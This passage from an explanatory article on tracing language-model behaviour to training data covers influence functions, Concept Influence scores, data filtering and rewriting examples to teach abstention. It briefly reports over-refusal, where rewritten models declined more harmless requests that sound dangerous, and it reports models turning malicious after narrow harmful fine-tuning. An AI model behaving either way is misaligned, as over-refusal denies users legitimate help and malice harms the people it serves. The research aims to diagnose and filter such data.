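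Berdoz and colleagues' version of the tail-patch test takes one training step on all the top texts together and counts a fall in the sentence's probability as well as a rise. On Wikipedia, a step on the top ten texts changed the probability by 78% for DABGO, 57% for BM25, 8.9% for TrackStar and 8.8% for random texts. TrackStar had easily beaten BM25 in the earlier study but did no better than chance here, so a method that succeeds in one tail-patch test may fail in another. Berdoz and colleagues also used smaller models, whole generated sentences and a version of TrackStar without one of its corrections, and any of these differences could have affected the result.

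For the retraining test, they used four sentences generated by the Gutenberg model. They removed the top 20, 50 or 100 texts chosen by each method, up to 0.6% of the training set, and trained again from scratch. The average loss on the sentences was highest after removing the texts DABGO chose. This result is valuable because retraining directly measures what the tail-patch test only approximates, and DABGO did best on both. But four sentences are too few to show how closely the two tests agree in general. The training texts also overlapped by half, so removing one could leave all its words in neighbouring texts. The best method for a small model trained on two million tokens of literature may also not be the best for a large one.

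### Scoring against a concept

If the lists contain too many texts that merely resemble the wording of the query, one remedy is to change the query. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the model's output with a measurement inside it. When a language model reads a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers can often find a direction $v$ in these numbers that corresponds to a trait such as malice or flattery. If $a(q, \theta)$ is the list of activations on the query, the strength of the trait is $v^\top a(q, \theta)$, and this takes the place of $f$ in the influence function:

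$$\nabla_\theta\big(v^\top a(q, \hat\theta)\big)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta).$$

The estimate is now of a training text's effect on the trait, regardless of the words the model used to express it. One query was an answer about revenge that encouraged violence but also mentioned privacy and free speech. The influential texts found by ordinary influence functions were on topics such as legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while those found by the new scores were on topics such as slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

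Kowal and colleagues also derive two shortcuts by dropping the Hessian and most of the gradient calculation. The simpler one, the vector filter, is $v^\top a(z_i)$, which measures how strongly the training text shows the trait. The other subtracts from this score the same measurement for the reply the model would have given anyway. If a training reply and the model's own reply both score 5, the vector filter ranks the text highly, but the difference is zero because training on it would teach the model little. For 1,000 texts, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the difference 142 seconds and the full method 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the Hessian.

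Researchers tested Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions by filtering data and retraining. They fine-tuned models with seven and eight billion parameters on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless and half was harmful, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Training on narrow harmful data like this can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. The researchers then removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples, trained again, and had another model rate the result for malice from 0 to 100. Concept Influence separated harmful examples from harmless ones better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the most influential part of the insecure-code data gave a malice score about ten times as high as training on all of it.

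The vector filter was competitive where the harmful data resembled the test conversations, but sometimes failed completely on a dataset of mathematical mistakes. It did best on OpenAssistant, a real set of conversations for training assistants. Fine-tuning on all the data raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest gave the same score for following instructions, with a malice score of 0.8.

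These results come from retraining, so they are better evidence than a tail-patch test. But they don't show that the scores measure how much the model depends on a text, because the vector filter doesn't estimate what the model would have been without that text. It finds texts with a trait, and training on such texts evidently helps produce that trait in the model. This may be enough for developers who want to clean a dataset.

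Filtering by trait doesn't always work. Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026) describes experiments on habits that OLMo models pick up during fine-tuning, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the examples that seemed responsible and retraining often had very little effect. A reader disputed the result on bold type in a reply, reporting a quick replication in which removing the bold type from the right examples did help. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) also found that no small set of examples was critical for learning a concept.

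### Rewriting the examples instead of removing them

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for another use for examples whose removal has little effect. They studied abstention, which is when a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For four language models, they scored every fine-tuning example by its influence on abstention and selected the top and bottom 2.5%. The top examples should encourage abstention and the bottom ones discourage it.

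After changing one of these groups, they retrained each model from the same starting point, with the data in a fixed order. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. They then kept each example's question but replaced its answer with a refusal to guess. The table shows how often the retrained models abstained when they should have.

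| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Top examples rewritten | Bottom examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting the selected examples worked better than rewriting random ones in every model. Rewriting them to encourage answers had the opposite effect. But the rewrites that encouraged abstention also made the models somewhat more likely to abstain when they should have answered. For OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77% to 71% or 68%.

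The side effect was larger when Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests. Rewriting the top examples raised OLMo2-7B's score on one safety test from 0.79 to 0.88, but lowered its score on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous from 0.52 to 0.25. Deleting examples again had little effect. The safety score was 0.784 whether the top or the bottom examples were removed, although the influence scores predict changes in opposite directions.

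Luo and colleagues point out that rewriting an answer is not the change whose effect an influence score predicts, because the new answer has a different gradient from the original. The success of rewriting therefore doesn't show that the scores accurately estimate the effect of leaving a text out.

The ranking is still somewhat informative, because it led to better choices than chance. A likely reason is that both ends of the ranking contain questions that are hard or impossible to answer, which makes them good places to teach abstention. One top example asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and its original answer is a refusal. One bottom example asks about an obscure comparison between two pieces of music, and its original answer is a bluff. But relevance alone doesn't explain the whole result. When Luo and colleagues chose the examples whose questions the model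 represented as most unanswerable, rewriting them to encourage abstention worked much less well, probably because many of the original answers were already refusals.

### Wrong scores or wrong expectations

When a top-ranked text seems irrelevant, the score may be wrong, because scores are computed from one finished model, approximate the curvature crudely, and tend to be small for whatever the model has learned well. The podcast advertisement and the datelines look like scoring errors. Such errors also seem to explain why, in Luo and colleagues' experiments, removing the examples with the most extreme scores was no more effective than removing random ones.

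But we may also be wrong to expect that a model learned a fact from pages that state it, or a rule of grammar from sentences that use it. In Sindlinger and colleagues' test, the model still learned most of the facts when the obvious sentences were removed from its training data. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues described earlier, removing top-ranked sentences that lacked a construction made the model worse at handling that construction than removing random sentences did. A test of precision would have counted those top-ranked sentences as misses, although the model did depend on them.

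A score can also identify the right document for the wrong reason. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2025 study in which Coalson and colleagues traced toxic language in a small model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at language in general. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues selected toxic tokens within the documents and penalised the model for learning them, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten.

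Matlin and colleagues recommend checking estimates that follow the training run against retraining on a small model, so that researchers can tell a bad estimate from a bad hypothesis about the data. A more direct test would use texts whose scores disagree with our expectations. For each fact a model knows, researchers would pick top-ranked texts that don't state it and an equal number of low-ranked texts that do. They would then retrain the model with each group removed, with both removed, and with the same number of random texts of similar length removed.

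| Texts removed | If the scores are wrong | If our expectations are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High score, does not state the fact | No worse than random | The fact is often lost |
| Low score, states the fact | The fact is often lost | No worse than random |
| Both groups | Like removing the texts that state it | Like removing the high-scoring texts |

We need to remove both groups together because either one may be enough to teach the model the fact. If the model keeps the fact when we remove either group alone but loses it when we remove both, each group was enough, and the scores and our expectations were both at least partly right. If the model still knows the fact after we remove both, it learned it from something in neither group.

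One retraining can test many facts at once. Researchers could randomly divide the 659 facts that Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia model knew among the four removals, about 165 facts to each, with a new division for each run. They would need to keep facts that share a name apart, since a text about one could affect the other. With 20 runs, each using a new seed, every fact would undergo each removal about five times. That would be enough to separate large effects from chance when averaged over all the facts. By the usual estimate, a model of that size takes about seven hours to train on one fast processor, so the experiment would take roughly 140 hours, plus time to compute the scores.
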